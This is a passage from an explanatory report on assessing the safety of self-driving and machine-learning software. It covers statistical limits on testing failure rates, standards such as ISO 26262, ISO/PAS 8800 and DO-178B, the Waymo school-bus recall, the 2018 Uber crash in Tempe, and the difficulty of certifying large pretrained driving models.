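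|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A carmaker could test the first rate, the limit proposed in the Chinese-led automotive project, in a few weeks. Testing the second would take a large fleet, and testing the third is not feasible. An informative (non-binding) annex to IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic for software that already has a history of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures, which include 30 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 and 3 billion for SIL 4.

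A test with one failure is still useful if the developers leave the system unchanged, but the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁷ would then take 47 million hours instead of 30 million.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 per cent confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs an initial estimate based on other evidence, such as the design and verification of a simple safety monitor.

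Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious way to do this. The assessor justifies one belief, for example 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹, and the method makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. Their formula then requires about 7.5 million failure-free hours, a quarter of the figure in the table, to give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁷. If the assessor starts with only 50 per cent confidence, the requirement returns to about 30 million hours. Good engineering evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if the assessor can justify the initial 90 per cent confidence.

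### When the hours stop counting

The result applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to the software restarts the count of test hours, unless the developer can show that the earlier data remain valid. If a company runs 1,000 cars day and night and releases a retrained network every six months, each version accumulates at most 4.4 million hours, so testing alone cannot establish a failure rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

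Even if developers extrapolate from the trend as they remove bugs, they may need impractically long testing to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this method to data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the developers removed the first bug to 0.08 per cent after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

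The test conditions must also match real use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete about 35,000 hours without a failure, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and then fail the next day. Similarly, the pedestrian detector might be tested only on roads without snow. If snow covers the road for 1 per cent of driving time in use, and the detector fails dangerously once in every 10,000 hours of driving on snow, then snow alone would add 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, ten times a limit of 10⁻⁷ that the test had apparently confirmed.

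Poor records can mislead an assessor too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can allow or block a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four were misses. The paper shows that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still make dangerously optimistic claims. More detailed logs leave some doubt, because if the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, someone still has to work out whether braking was necessary.

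### What standards rely on instead

Because developers cannot test long enough, standards for the most critical functions rely mainly on careful development, protective architecture and monitoring in use. The evidence that these measures prevent accidents is uneven.

#### Careful development

Aviation has the best record. According to Daniels and Tudor, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. They count 27,012 commercial jets in service. If a fleet of that size had flown 3,000 hours per aircraft each year for 30 years, it would have completed about 2.4 billion hours, and the upper bound on the rate of such losses would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The record is still impressive, but the true bound is higher because the real fleet was smaller for most of that time.

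The safety record of airliners does not show how much DO-178B contributed to it, because airliners also have redundant systems, trained pilots and independent accident investigators, and there is no comparable fleet without the standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that the practices recommended for critical software are effective. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) shows about a system's dependability.

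Software has contributed to accidents when it correctly implemented bad requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software was following its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor had failed.

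This is a problem for machine learning, because DO-178B has its best record in turning requirements into code, and the requirements are the weakest part of a learned component. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that careful development is evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. Nobody can make that argument for a detector known to miss some pedestrians. The AI standards also lack a long accident record that could serve as evidence instead, since ISO/PAS 8800 is only two years old.

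#### Protective architecture

Redundancy works well against random hardware faults but is less effective against design faults. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment in which separately written programs were very reliable individually but failed on the same inputs more often than expected. A later analysis of the same data estimated that a majority vote among three versions would still improve reliability by a factor of five to nine, though this is far less than if the versions had failed independently.

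Butler and Finelli add that developers cannot confirm independence by experiment at very low failure rates, because this would require the same impossible amount of testing. Separate neural networks can also make the same errors. The case for a simple conventional guard, such as a radar monitor, is stronger because engineers can assess it with established methods. The guard must still cover the hazard, and its record in other products does not show that it will.

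#### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can reveal a problem without solving it, as a recall of Waymo's driverless taxis shows. The company changed its software to stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, and said it had completed the update on 17 November 2025. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), most of the incidents under investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles.

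In one case in Austin, Texas, a taxi stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The software update may have reduced violations, but confirming that would require knowing how many buses the cars met before and after it. The reported incidents do show that neither the update nor remote assistance reliably prevented violations.

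### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies' 2025 report reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning in physical systems. Its committee found that current learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use. Their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that the components will work equally well in all operating conditions. The committee also found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both.

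The committee's baseline error rate of 10⁻⁹ is too strict for many products, since SIL 2 permits up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. But the committee's practical conclusion does not depend on that figure. If no learned component can reach the target by itself, engineers have to design a system that can, for example by adding other sensors or detecting when the component is uncertain.

The National Academies' committee considers existing guidance insufficient and wants new standards, regulations and test methods. It would require manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before widespread use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after an accident. It also proposes an independent, publicly funded body to which companies would report crashes and near misses. Experts would regularly change the test scenarios so that developers could not design a product just to pass them.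 These proposals would help collect the evidence that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, though near misses are useful only if companies recognise and report them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

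The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. At the impact speed of 39 mph (63 km/h), a car travels about 98 metres in that time, and it needs about 23 metres to stop with the braking figures used earlier for the radar monitor. But the system changed its classification of her several times and did not predict that she would cross the car's lane, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. The safety driver was watching a video. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

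The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes. Several existing or later provisions addressed these problems:

| Problem | Relevant provision | Position in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | ISO 21448: find and reduce unsafe scenarios | Not yet published |
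| The driver stopped watching the road | ISO 21448: consider foreseeable misuse | Not yet published |
| The car's factory emergency braking was off, and Uber's braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision | ISO 26262: analyse hazards and set safety requirements | Published in 2011 for mass-produced cars |
| Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan | ISO 26262: plan and manage safety work | Published in 2011 for mass-produced cars |

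WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported the limits of Uber's braking system. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the SUV's factory braking system had been deactivated, and Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had no safety plan.

Uber's test car was outside the scope of ISO 26262, and no law required the company to follow the standard, though it could have done so voluntarily. Arizona's oversight committee had met only twice, and state officials had collected no safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB found that tests on public roads needed risk management requirements.

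A competent hazard analysis would very probably have covered the case of a pedestrian crossing in an unexpected place while the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off. Conformity might not have saved Herzberg, though, because a company can write a safety plan and fail to supervise its drivers. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the technology of the time could have solved the problem.

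### Large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and text to produce driving actions, such as a planned path. Its developers may start with a large model that another company trained on internet data, then train it further on driving data. No published safety standard is specific to these models, but several documents are broad enough to cover them.

| Document | Does it cover a large pretrained model? | Main difficulty |
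|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in a safety-related function of a mass-produced vehicle | The developer must link safety requirements to data requirements |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, as part of a driving function that depends on sensing | The model may behave unexpectedly in scenarios nobody thought to test |
| UL 4600 | Yes, as part of an autonomous vehicle | The safety case has to justify relying on the supplier's model |
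| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes, but it only gives advice | The model may belong in Class III, for which no adequate methods exist |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Not if its training includes learning without labelled answers | The first issue covers only supervised learning |

If the supplier keeps its training data secret, the carmaker cannot check whether the data include enough wheelchair users, are labelled correctly or have been tampered with. It also cannot trace a dangerous error back to the examples that caused it. A contract can require the supplier to answer questions, but the carmaker may be unable to verify the answers.

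Secret training data can also undermine the test results. Suppose half of the carmaker's test pictures were in the supplier's training set, and the model misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in those pictures but 5 per cent in new ones. The measured miss rate would be about 2.6 per cent, roughly half the true rate. The carmaker can avoid this by recording new test scenes after the supplier has finished training, but it still would not know what the model learned.

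Bisconti and Galisai argue that requiring providers to control all their data would block legitimate products, while ignoring data would leave AI untrustworthy. They would require more control where the risk is higher. This is sensible for a dashboard assistant, but for emergency braking it would again require control that the carmaker does not have. In that case, a conventional guard could perform the safety function if it reduces the risk enough without the model.

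The National Academies' committee sees benefits in large models, such as translating written specifications into formal ones, but concludes that their performance falls short of safety standards and that their size has so far made explanation and traceability virtually impossible. The committee's evidence extends only to the end of 2024, and models have improved greatly since. But better average performance does not show what is in the training data or establish an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research group, also distinguishes better benchmark results from guaranteed reliability.

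### Do standards lag too far behind?

IEC 61508's current edition predates modern image recognition, and TR 5469 was largely written before ChatGPT. The National Academies' committee acknowledges that standards and regulations develop slowly, especially when countries have to agree. As interim measures, it suggests guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under supervision.

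Defenders reply that a clause that sets a goal can outlast the technology of its time. DO-178B, published in 1992, partly supports them, because its successor made minimal changes to the core text 19 years later. But its objectives lasted partly because programmers were still turning requirements into code. Structural coverage lost much of its value once training replaced programming, even though the goal of finding unintended behaviour remained sound.

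A general goal can also stay current because it leaves someone else to work out how to meet it. "Use representative data" applies as well to a vision-language-action model as to a small pedestrian detector, but it does not help an assessor who cannot see the data. The criticism that standards lag behind technology is therefore strongest for test methods and acceptance limits, which need frequent revision, and weakest for duties such as analysing hazards and investigating incidents. ISO 26262 began calling for a safety plan more than six years before Uber's car hit Herzberg, and a newer standard would not have helped unless someone had made Uber follow it.
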